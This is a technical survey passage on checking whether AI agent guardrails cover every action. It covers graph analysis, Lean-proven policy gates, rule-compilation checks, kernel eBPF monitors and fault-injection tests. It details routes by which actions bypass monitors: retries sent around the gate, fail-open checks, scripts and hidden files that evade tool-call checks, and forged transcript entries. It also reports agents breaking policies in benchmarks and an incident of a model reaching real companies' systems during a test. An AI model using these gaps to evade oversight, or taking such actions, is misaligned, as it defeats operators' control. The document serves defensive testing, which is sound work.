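To run the automaton against the graph, the analyzer searches over pairs of a node and a state. Six nodes and three states make at most 18 pairs, so the search finishes even though the retry edge allows infinitely many paths. It finds the double refund like this:

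```
(start, waiting)
(read_message, waiting)
(route, waiting)
(human_approval, waiting)          approval
(issue_large_refund, approved)     refund
(issue_large_refund, waiting)      refund: violated
```

Agentproof compiles rules written in a small language into automata of this kind. That language can't express the shop's rule directly because its ordering rules can refer only to later events. Xavier and colleagues list operators that refer to the past as future work. Their example rule for software deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "eventually", so the approval comes after the deployment. The automaton for this rule reports a violation only if a second deployment arrives before an approval does, so a run that deploys once and never gets approval passes.

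All 15 policies in the paper fit the language, but the same team wrote both. The researchers acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose requirements that didn't fit.

### The 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, and ten violated a policy requiring a human node. The structural defects were two dead ends, a loop with no way out, a router with the wrong kind of edges and a tool node with no tools listed. Most of these bugs have little to do with guardrails, because an agent that stops halfway has not skipped a check.

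The 55% comes from the weak test, which found no human node in ten workflows, though some of them may not have needed one. The researchers count one of the ten as a false positive and report a precision of 0.75 after excluding the cases they considered arguable, which implies three clear violations, one false positive and six arguable cases. The other eight workflows have a human node but, like the shop's graph, could still contain a path around it.

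The researchers deliberately wrote workflows with defects and known bad patterns so that the tool would have something to find. Both percentages therefore depend on how many faulty workflows they wrote, and neither is a rate for deployed systems. They plan a larger study of workflows from public code repositories.

The results do show an advantage over testing. The team generated ten random runs per workflow and also checked the rules against the workflow graphs. For two common kinds of rule, the graph search found everything the random runs had found, plus a missing review after an email draft, on a path that none of the random runs had taken. The structural checks are also fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, so a company could run them every time somebody changes a workflow. They would then also detect a branch that an attacker adds around an approval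 step, provided the attacker can't alter the build system that runs them.

### When the graph doesn't match the agent

These guarantees apply to the extracted graph, which may be wrong. Agentproof reproduced all nodes and edges correctly in 27 test cases, but those used simplified stand-ins for framework code. In LangGraph, it identifies human nodes by looking for "human" in their names. If the shop calls its approval step manager_review, Agentproof classifies it as an LLM step and raises a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. A step called notify_human_team that only sends a message would count as a human node. The search would then delete it and could pass a graph in which nobody approves anything. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for LangGraph's interrupt markers, which show where a run pauses.

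A correct graph can also go out of date, because some frameworks let a running program add agents to a team or change the transitions between them. The guarantee then lapses until somebody analyzes the new graph.

A more basic difficulty is that many agents have hardly any graph. They consist of one model that calls tools from a list in a loop. If check_refund_policy and issue_large_refund are in the same node, the graph doesn't specify their order, which depends on the model's output.

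Agentproof's rules about order can miss violations here, because a tool node produces events for all its declared tools at once. A node that lists both `deploy` and `approve` satisfies the deployment rule even if the model never calls `approve`. The strong test reports any sensitive tool that the agent can reach without passing a human node, but a developer could satisfy it by putting one human node in front of the whole box. The manager would then approve once at the start, and the model could issue any number of refunds afterwards.

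### Looking for missing checks in the harness

Ordinary code in an LLM agent's harness determines whether a check runs before an action. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited this code for agents that people install on their own computers, where the harness can run shell commands, read files and use stored passwords. They wrote rules for two existing analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep matches patterns in source code. CodeQL runs queries over a database of the program and can follow some data from one function to another.

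The researchers based their custom rules on 229 published security advisories for OpenClaw, a popular LLM agent, and tested them on 217 advisories published later. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws with general-purpose rules and 66.8% with the custom rules. CodeQL detected 13.8% with general-purpose rules and 75.1% with the custom ones. The researchers' examples of harness flaws include a permission check placed after the effect it should prevent and a loader that runs a skill's setup code before the permission check. They also point out that a model's refusal is useless if the code that parses its output drops the refusal.

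Even the better set of rules missed about a quarter of known, published flaws. A missing authorization check, which the researchers treat as a separate category, is hard for this method to find because there is no faulty line to match. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which functions need a check, and the tool then looks for any that lack one. The CodeQL queries typically look for the check within the same function, so the tool can raise a false alarm when the check is in the calling function. The tool may well accept a check that tests the wrong user.

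Zhang and colleagues also tried the rules on current code and found that people had to sort through many false alarms by hand. Rules like these help a reviewer find missing checks, but a clean result doesn't show that no checks are missing. Other scanners don't look at whether a check runs before the action. The scanner in *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in a test set, but it looks for dangerous data flows, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, and follows data only within single functions. In guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues combine a static stage with measurements of running agents.

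### Proving that the gate decides correctly

A formal proof can cover all cases, but it needs a precise statement to prove. A gate's decision is easier to state precisely than the behavior of a whole harness. *LEANGUARD* places a gate between the model and its tools and writes the gate's policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Unlike Agentproof's rules, LEANGUARD's policies can refer to the past. They can require that something held at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once before, or that it has held ever since some earlier event. For example, the shop could require that the agent has looked up an order before refunding it.

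With *c* standing for the proposed call, the facts about the backend and the history so far, the gate's decision *D* is:

*D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no rule had an error

The last condition makes the gate fail closed. Suppose a rule permits a refund if the order has not already been refunded, but the database field recording refunds is missing. A program might treat the missing field as false, which would satisfy the rule and allow the refund. *LEANGUARD* counts the missing field as an error and denies the call.

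The researchers defined the meaning of a policy twice, once as the code that runs and once, independently, in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about order in time. They proved that for every history, the code returns true exactly when the logical definition does, and extended the proof to the full decision, including errors. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so the gate doesn't need to prove anything while the agent runs.

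The design also binds a customer's confirmation to one exact action, including its arguments and the state of the backend at the time, and each confirmation can be used only once. The gate records a call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the result of the first attempt is still unknown. This would have stopped the shop's double refund after the timeout.

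The proofs can't catch a policy rule that is wrong or missing. For τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, the policies came to 45 rules in 583 lines. An LLM tool drafted the rules from the written policies, and people corrected them. The proofs also assume that the gate receives true facts about the backend and that every consequential tool call passes through the gate.

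The team ran five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, compared with none when the gate was on. Task success fell from 72.7% without the gate to 70.9% with a gate that explained its denials, a difference that could be chance. *LEANGUARD* describes its zero violations as holding by construction, because the gate passes on only the calls it allows and the same rules define a violation. The zero confirms that the gate worked as designed in the benchmark's harness, but it doesn't measure how often another harness would send calls around the gate.

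A second measure didn't reach zero, as an LLM judge with the full written policy still flagged 88 episodes (6.5%) in which the gate had allowed every call. Sometimes the judge was wrong, and sometimes the written policy contained a requirement that nobody had put into Lean. In a few cases the confirmation itself was faulty. A model simulated the screen on which customers confirm, and one of the recorded approvals was missing the customer's payment limit, so the gate applied its rules correctly to an incorrect record.

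On DTap, a platform for testing agents against attackers' instructions, direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents read-only permission. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm was in the content of the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount, and no check on tool calls can stop that.

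### Rules that can never work

A gate can apply its rules perfectly and still do nothing useful if the rules don't fit the tools. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens when an LLM turns a written policy into rules. Each rule names a condition and the tools it guards. NOMOS compares the rule with the published list of tools and their arguments, using two small tables that list which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition reads. The comparison takes milliseconds and needs no theorem prover.

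From the policies of the τ²-bench airline and shop, the LLM produced 79 and 53 candidate rules. The comparison repaired or rejected 29 and 7 of them for structural defects:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Customers must log in before any tool runs, including the tools that log them in | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | Approval to look up a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
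| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | An insurance rule on a tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | A login rule where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| The rule guards every tool and can't be narrowed | A compensation rule on all tools | 11 | 2 |

To test whether the checks matter, Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates and compiled it with every check turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never work. With the checks on, every rule could work.

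Most of these defects make a gate block too much, but a mismatched argument can also make it block too little. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in material the agent reads, a compiled rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is called `recipients`. Because the rule treated a missing argument as no violation, it never blocked anything. In AgentDojo's office-work suite, five of the six places where the gate attached its rules to tools had this kind of mismatch and did nothing. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% with no gate. This is a failure of sensitivity, like the AWS sample's hook that ignores numbers, and comparing argument names was enough to find it.

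In one suite, which tests agents using the messaging app Slack, repairing the rule reduced the number of attacks that executed from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rule blocks any recipient the user didn't name.

The violation counts on τ²-bench come from hand-written rules separate from the gate's own, which makes them more informative than counts based on the gate's rules. The airline agent broke the policy in 234 of 353 calls that changed data (66.3%) without the gate and in 3 of 116 (2.6%) with it. The shop agent did so in 188 of 611 (30.8%) without the gate and in 40 of 582 (6.9%) with it. The rates without the gate depend on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, they fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, while the rates with the gate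 are 2.6% and 5.3%.

Of the 40 remaining violations at the shop, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. Another 14 involved the rule about customer confirmation, which didn't apply to the tool for changing a customer's address. A gate that receives every call will still allow any call that no rule covers.

The checks examine one rule at a time and don't compare its meaning with the policy. Two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. In a phone-company policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check, and the researchers caught the error only by replaying old conversations. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

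### The code around the gate

Showing that every executed action follows the policy takes two statements, where *c* is again the situation in which the agent proposes a call:

1. If *D*(*c*) = allow, then *c* satisfies the policy.
2. If the harness executes a call proposed in situation *c*, then *D*(*c*) = allow.

*LEANGUARD* proves statement 1 for all its policies. Statement 2 is about the harness. The researchers built a harness that is meant to satisfy it, but their guarantee assumes that no consequential call takes another route. NOMOS's static checks don't address statement 2 either, because they read rules and tool descriptions and never the harness. A developer who takes over a proven gate might write this:

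```python
def run_tool(call):
    if gate.check(call) == "allow":
        return tools[call.name](**call.args)
    return "denied"

def retry_after_timeout(call):
    return tools[call.name](**call.args)
```

The theorem about `gate.check` remains true even after somebody adds a second function that sends retries straight to the payment service. Those retries run without a verdict and without the record that would have prevented a double refund. LEANGUARD replayed 7,720 gate decisions and reproduced every one, but replay wouldn't reveal these retries because a call that never reaches the gate leaves no decision to replay.

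The labels from the 2002 Linux analysis would suit this problem. If the code that executes tools accepted only calls labeled "checked", and only the gate could attach that label, a type checker would report an error in `retry_after_timeout`. This would cover every path written in the harness, but not a shell command that the model composes while running, because that command isn't in the source code. *LEANGUARD* refused 2,728 general shell commands on DTap because it couldn't determine what they would do. Refusing such commands prevents them from running unchecked, but a coding agent under the same rule could hardly do its job.

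## Measurements that compare a guardrail's log with an independent record

A guardrail's log has no record of actions that never reached the guardrail, such as the refund for order 1002 or the retries in the code above. Nobody can measure coverage from the log alone, because the number of missing actions is unknown.

Let *E* be the set of actions that took effect and *G* the set of actions with a verdict in the guardrail's log. Coverage is then

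|*E* ∩ *G*| / |*E*|

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the Action Coverage Rate, for whether policy-relevant actions appear in the record at all. An auditor who has only the guardrail's log must use *G* in place of *E*, so the fraction becomes |*G*| / |*G*|. This is 100% for every guardrail, even one that the harness rarely calls.

An auditor can compare the guardrail's log with a second record written by something other than the guardrail. An action that appears only in the second record ran without a verdict. An action that the guardrail allowed but the second record lacks may never have happened, or may have happened somewhere that record doesn't cover. *Hearsay* (2026) uses this two-way comparison to audit harnesses. A separate process keeps a ledger of every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and comparing the harness's own record with that ledger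 reveals omissions and fabrications. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires a second record that every relevant action must reach. Even then, the comparison can't rule out an action that bypassed both records.

A ledger of model traffic would contain the model's request to run a script, but not the payments the script made. The payment service's records would contain those payments, but not the emails the agent sent or the files it deleted. An auditor who wants one record of everything an agent does on a machine has to get it from the operating system.

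Two files are not independent records if the same program writes both. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that the process under audit writes the agent's transcript to files that the agent's own tools can modify. In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail instead. All three command-line agents in the comparison accepted a forged transcript entry as a user's message when they resumed a session.

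### What a kernel sensor records

A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. This applies to the harness, any script it launches, and any program that script launches.

eBPF programs can record these requests. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, each program attaches to a hook, such as a system call or a network event, and runs whenever execution passes that point. A kernel sensor is a set of these programs that record which process did what, to which file or address, and when.

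Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, its verifier rejects any program that might crash the system or never finish. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* notes that these restrictions also limit what such a program can compute. The verifier doesn't consider the program's purpose, so a sensor can pass and still lack hooks for many of the events its owner wants to record.

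By default, only privileged processes can load eBPF programs. An agent running under an ordinary user account therefore can't load its own, which is much of the reason the kernel's record is independent of the agent. This separation is lost if the agent has administrator rights. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a kernel tracker for LLM agents, lists what its users have to trust: the kernel, the verifier and runtime, and the privileged component that loads the tracker.

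Suppose the shop's agent has a shell tool, and the model writes a script called retry.py and runs it. The two records might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
guardrail log
10:30:02  ALLOW  shell("python retry.py")

kernel record
10:30:02  process 4120 (harness) starts process 4133 (python retry.py)
10:30:02  process 4133 opens /shop/payment_key
10:30:03  process 4133 connects to the payment service
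10:30:04  process 4133 connects to the payment service
```

The guardrail's log contains one harmless-looking command. The kernel record contains two connections to the payment service that don't appear in any verdict, but it doesn't include payment amounts.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that captures both an agent's model traffic and its kernel events. It infers which records belong together from three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether a file name or address in the reply also appears in the system call. Following the process tree also removes most events from unrelated programs. In one test, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The monitor merged 521 events from that run into 37, and a second language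 model judged the result to be an attack. Monitoring added an average of 2.9% to running time.

Links of this kind are good enough for investigating an incident, but they are partly guesses, since two actions in the same half-second can be hard to tell apart. Coverage is easier to measure when the exact actions are known in advance.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

guardscope, the measurement framework by Toyoda and colleagues, begins with a list of the 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect. The researchers drew up the list from the way real harnesses work. Two AI models proposed and criticized candidates along with them. Nobody has shown that the list is complete.

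The table groups the paths into nine families and lists the outcomes the researchers derived for three placements. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the deployment connects its parts.

| Family | Path | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process | A tool whose effect stays in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| In-process | Tool code that opens files or connections itself | No | No | Yes |
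| Spawned processes | A command that finishes within the tool call | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spawned processes | A process that keeps running afterwards | No | No | Yes |
| Network egress | A direct connection that is not a tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Network egress | A request to a helper program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server | A tool call through input and output pipes | No | Yes | Yes |
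| Local tool server | A tool call over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nested call | A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation | Work that the harness passes to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Deferred execution | A job for a scheduler or background service | No | No | Depends |
| Outside tool calls | The harness acts directly on the model's text | No | No | Yes |
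| Outside tool calls | A protocol message other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Outside tool calls | A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

Some of these paths differ only in timing. The guardrail's verdict on a tool call covers a command that finishes before the call returns. But if the shop's agent runs a command that leaves a process running, that process can contact the payment service an hour later without another guardrail check. A scheduled job is even harder to trace, because the program that eventually runs it isn't descended from the harness process.

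The researchers infer that harness permissions don't check files opened by a tool's own code, and they give Claude Code's file tools as an example. But Claude Code's hooks can deny a call to one of those tools before it runs, so it is debatable to classify the whole action as unchecked, even though no further check happens when the tool accesses the file.

The eight placements range from no control to a control in the kernel. Three are gateways. The basic one checks tool calls to HTTP servers, another adds a network block on direct connections, and a third also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Three more are in the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine that inspects the arguments of each call.

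In theory, a plain gateway can check one of the 15 paths, harness permissions can check five, and the kernel can check 13. Five paths bypass every placement ranked below the kernel: tool code that acts directly, requests to local helpers, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Adding a gateway to harness permissions doesn't close these gaps, because neither control is on those paths. Among the existing products that Toyoda and colleagues sorted by placement, gateways were the largest group, and only one product enforced policies in the kernel.

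### How a measurement runs

guardscope measures a deployment in a fixed order:

1. A program called the runner sets up the harness, the guardrail and the tool servers. It records the exact version of each so that other people can repeat the run.
2. The runner sends the probe described earlier, which the guardrail has to deny before the run can continue.
3. The runner opens the measurement window and replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
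4. Each tool call carries a correlation identifier, a label that travels inside the message. The guardrail copies the label into its decision record, which ties that decision to that call.
5. The runner closes the window and collects the guardrail's records, the harness's records and the kernel record. The kernel record comes from Tracee, an eBPF sensor that only the runner controls.
6. A program called the reconciler compares the records and assigns each action an outcome.

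The probe is necessary because a guardrail's container can start before the guardrail is ready to enforce anything. If the runner opened the window too early, it would count actions as bypassed when the guardrail was still loading. A probe that the guardrail should refuse is useful well beyond this setup, but here it only tests readiness.

Actions that bypass the guardrail leave no decision record, so they have no identifier to match. The reconciler identifies them by their targets, which the researchers fix in advance. If only one of the 15 actions writes to a certain file, a write to that file in the kernel record must come from that action. This avoids the guesswork of matching events by time.

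An action counts as checked if the guardrail decided to allow or deny it, bypassed if it took effect without any enforcement point evaluating it, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it. The reconciler can also return "indeterminate". A tool call that should have a decision record but lacks one counts as a finding, not as noise. The guardrail never assigns these outcomes itself, and without the kernel sensor, guardscope labels every result self-reported and unverified.

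### What the runs found

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi. They used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for the gateway placements and the ActPlane control (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) for the kernel. Seven of the 15 test actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened direct network connections.

| Placement | Paths checked on paper (of 15) | Test actions checked | Other test actions |
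|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None | All unchecked |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | HTTP tool calls | All unchecked |
| The same, plus a block on direct connections | 1 | HTTP tool calls | 2 prevented, the rest unchecked |
| The same, plus local tool servers | 3 | 7 | 2 prevented, 6 unchecked |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 7 | 8 unchecked |
| Harness permissions plus gateway | 5 | 7 | 8 unchecked |
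| Policy engine in the harness | 5 | 7 | 8 unchecked |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 13 | 7 | 8 unchecked |

In the runs, the harness permissions and the gateway both covered tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect without any evaluation. The gateway only added information about some of the calls that the harness already checked, although a company using both might reasonably think it had two layers of protection.

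ActPlane's result was nearly the opposite. It allowed six actions after checking them and killed one, a process that the harness had started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message sent over UDP, a protocol its hooks didn't cover. The kernel's 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for a control in that position, because a real control covers only the paths for which somebody has installed a hook.

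ActPlane and the harness controls would complement each other because they missed different actions. Harness permissions checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the remaining eight actions, for a total of 14 out of 15. In another run, the network block prevented two connections, including the last action, the UDP message. These results come from separate runs, and nobody ran the controls together. The kernel run also needed a different machine with one particular version of Linux, because ActPlane's programs failed to load on the two other versions the researchers tried. A routine system update could apparently disable ActPlane's checks.

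With the plain gateway, the OpenClaw harness gave the same counts as Pi. Two types of processor also gave the same counts for five of the placements. This suggests that the counts depend more on where the check is placed than on which harness is used.

But the 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through pipes, tool code that acts directly, and direct network connections. The researchers derived the outcomes for the other 11 from the designs. At least one derived entry looks too pessimistic. A plain gateway may check a tool's own call to a tool server if the tool sends that call through the gateway, but the researchers list such calls as unchecked for harness permissions plus a gateway.

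The entry for commands could mislead a buyer in the opposite direction, by wrongly suggesting that every new process gets a verdict. Toyoda and colleagues derive that harness permissions check a command launched as a subprocess, but in the runs, none of the three harness placements checked the actions that started processes. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the subprocess path isn't among the four they count as exercised, and the test actions presumably started their processes from inside tool code.

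The researchers chose the mix of actions, so their count of eight unchecked actions out of 15 also doesn't estimate how often a working agent acts without a guardrail check. An agent that only calls HTTP tools might have no unchecked actions at all. Even when a guardrail does check an action, its decision may be wrong.

The prevented outcomes depend on the network block actually being in place, and operators can get this wrong. In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. According to Google, the model stopped each time it recognized that it had reached a real company. Irregular, the firm that ran the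 test, said that internet access was unintentionally available. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Sabin cites an unnamed source who said that the AI labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. In either case, trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before the exercise started would probably have exposed the open connection.

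### Actions inside scripts

guardscope's actions were deliberately simple. Zheng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on AgentSight, tested ActPlane on a harder problem, in which the agent writes a forbidden action into a file and runs it later. They took 38 rules from the instructions that 15 software projects give to coding agents, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, an AI agent produced two sequences of steps that complied and three that violated it, for a total of 190.

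The three violations differ in where the forbidden step is. In a direct violation, it is in the tool call. In a script violation, it is in a script that the agent writes and then runs, so the tool call that runs it contains only the script's name. In a hidden violation, it is in another file, and an innocent-looking command triggers it.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. One of the three asked a language model about each call, another matched patterns, as Claude Code's hooks can, and the third, FIDES, tracked data flow between tools. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, which made up a third of the total, but the three tool-call checks got almost none of the hidden ones right.

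ActPlane can follow an action into a script because it labels processes and files. The agent's process gets a label, which passes to every process it starts and every file it writes. A rule can then stop any process with that label from running `git commit` unless the tests have succeeded since the last change to the source code. The rule applies whether the commit command was in a tool call or in a script from half an hour earlier.

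Even with its better reach, ActPlane still needed good rules. A language model translated the projects' instructions into ActPlane's rule language, and some of the rules were too narrow. After the model revised them once, using the missed cases as feedback, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure comes from the same cases used for the revision, so it is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, mostly because some rules were too broad. The tool-call checks intervened wrongly in 24 to 28.

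ActPlane can block a system call before the kernel carries it out, or kill the process afterwards. Killing the process is usually soon enough if the program has only just started, but not if it has already sent a payment request. In guardscope's run, ActPlane used tracepoints, which are hooks that its developers use for observing and killing processes. The only denial in that run was a kill, so the run doesn't show whether ActPlane can block an action before it happens.

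Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a kernel hook that somebody has configured. An agent that used its own program in place of `git` would avoid a rule that matches the command's name, although the program's file writes and network connections would still reach their hooks. The checks take only 1.9% of running time for an agent workload with 32 active rules.

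The researchers also ran 361 workplace and assistant tasks from a safety benchmark. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 and missed the other 28. It also triggered on 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. Some of the 28 misses involved harmful text in a message or file, which ActPlane isn't designed to assess. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside the service's own container. ActPlane had a rule covering the intended effect in these cases, but none of its hooks monitored the route the agent took.

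A refund is an effect of that kind. It happens in the payment service's database, probably on another company's computers, so finding refunds that have no verdict still requires the payment service's records, as it did for order 1002.

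## Controlled tests that delay, break or remove the check

The refund for order 1005 looked correct in the shop's log, but the harness would have issued it whatever the check decided. A tester can expose this fault by delaying, breaking or removing the check and watching the payment service.

For these tests, the shop needs a copy of its system with the same harness and guardrail but a test payment service that moves no money. A script can replace the model and always output issue_refund(1001, 240), so every run proposes the same action. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used scripted requests and no language model to test OPCP, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. They kept a ledger of effects separate from OPCP's own log, so they could detect an effect that had happened twice even when the reply was "ok".

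### A refund that the guardrail must refuse

In the simplest test, the tester sends a harmless action that the policy forbids and confirms at the target that nothing happened. For example, the tester sends the 240-dollar refund without an approval to a test payment service that accepts any refund, so that only the guardrail can stop it. The guardrail's log should show a denial, and the payment service should show no payment. Toyoda and colleagues send a probe of this kind before each guardscope run. On its live system, the shop could try a one-cent refund to its own card, under an order number that its rules always reject.

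If the payment does go out, the guardrail's log helps to locate the fault:

- With no verdict in the log, the call went around the guardrail, so coverage failed.
- An allow means that the rule is wrong or that the guardrail didn't read the amount.
- A deny that finished after the payment started is a failure of ordering.
- A deny that finished before the payment started means that the harness ignores verdicts, so dependence failed.

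The harness's own record of a call can be misleading. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* documents a commercial guardrail that developers can add to OpenAI's Agents SDK. When its wrapper denies a tool call, it returns the denial as the tool's output, and the SDK records the call as "completed". A tester who counted completed calls would conclude that a blocked refund had gone through. A tester who checks too early can make the opposite mistake and miss a refund that is still waiting in a queue. The tester has to wait longer than the slowest retry before concluding that nothing happened.

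### Holding the check back

To test ordering, the tester makes the guardrail very slow and sees whether the refund waits. A fixed delay would work, but it is simpler to hold the check until the tester releases it:

```python
def test_refund_waits_for_check():
    shop = test_shop(model_output="issue_refund(1001, 240)")
    shop.guardrail.hold()                    # the check can start but not finish
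    shop.send("My coffee machine arrived broken")
    wait(seconds=10)
    assert shop.guardrail.has_started
    assert shop.payments == []               # no payment while the check is held

    shop.guardrail.release("allow")
    wait(seconds=10)
    assert shop.payments == [(1001, 240)]    # the refund follows the verdict
```

If the first assertion fails, nothing called the guardrail. The second tests whether the guardrail finishes before the action runs. An input guardrail in OpenAI's default parallel mode would fail it, because the agent doesn't wait for the guardrail to finish. The third catches a false pass, because if the refund never goes out, something other than the guardrail may have been blocking it all along.

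The ten-second wait has to be shorter than the harness's time limit for the check. Otherwise the test measures what happens after a timeout, which needs its own test. In Arcjet's wrapper, the tool's time limit covers both the check and the tool, so a slow check can allow a refund but leave too little time for it to run.

When a test holds the check back, one run is enough to show whether the harness waits for it before making the payment. Running the normal system many times can still miss the fault. If the payment goes through before the check finishes in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no fault in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it takes 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the test machine is as busy as the live one. On an idle machine, the check may finish first every time. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents,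 makes the same case for injecting faults deliberately, since many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

The delay has to be in the check, because slowing down the payment service gives the guardrail more time to finish and hides the fault.

### Breaking the check

A guardrail can raise an error, take too long or return something the harness can't interpret. The tester causes each of these in turn and records whether the refund still goes out:

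```python
def test_broken_check():
    for fault in ["error", "timeout", "empty reply",
                  "garbled reply", "unknown verdict"]:
        shop = test_shop(model_output="issue_refund(1001, 240)")
        shop.guardrail.fail_with(fault)
        shop.send("My coffee machine arrived broken")
        wait_for_timeouts_and_retries()
        print(fault, "fails open" if shop.payments else "fails closed")
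```

The first run should use a working guardrail that allows the refund, to show that the payment can go out at all. In every test that then delays, breaks or removes the check, the shop should want the system to fail closed, meaning that the refund is blocked. For a filter that only checks whether replies are polite, failing open may be better, because otherwise an outage of the filter would stop the agent from replying.

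Each fault needs its own run because the harness may handle them in different places. An error might trigger code that stops the run, while a garbled reply might reach a line such as `if verdict != "deny": pay()`, which pays unless the verdict is exactly `"deny"`. The NOMOS rule about message recipients had a similar flaw, since it treated a missing argument as no violation.

Arcjet's product can fail open or closed, depending on how a developer calls it. Its wrapper for tools denies the call by default if it can't reach a decision. Its direct function, `guard()`, which developers use to screen a customer's message before the agent starts, fails open. Arcjet warns that "an ALLOW is not proof the rules ran" and tells developers who need to fail closed to also call `hasFailedOpen()`. If a developer omits that call, every message gets through when Arcjet's service is unreachable, and the program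 receives the same ALLOW as it would after a real check. An auditor who treats each ALLOW as evidence of a check would count all of those messages as checked.

Arcjet also tells developers using the Python version of the SDK not to signal a denial by raising an exception inside the guardrail, because either the exception halts the run or the SDK's default error handler suppresses it.

Another case is the Claude Code hook type that calls a tool on an MCP server and uses the reply as the verdict. According to Anthropic, Claude Code waits for a server that is still connecting, up to a time limit. If the server still isn't connected, or if the tool reports an error, the hook produces a non-blocking error and the action continues. A shop that keeps its refund rules on such a server should therefore repeat the test with the server switched off, because testing only with a server that answers "deny"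 would not reveal this failure.

Researchers have published many fault-injection studies of agents, but these mostly break components around the guardrail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects errors, delays, silent drops and altered data at the connection between agents and tool servers. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) is about faults in agents' tool actions. No published study appears to have injected such faults into the guardrails of several agent products and counted how many fail open, so there is no failure rate to quote. Tools for such a study exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a program that can delay a tool or model call, make it time out or replace its result with malformed output. If a guardrail is a language model, a tester could probably inject the same faults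 into its model call.

### Taking the check out

The next test checks the shop's test suite. A developer replaces the guardrail with one that allows every action and runs the usual tests. At least one should fail. If they all pass, someone could delete the guardrail by accident and the shop wouldn't find out until it had lost money.

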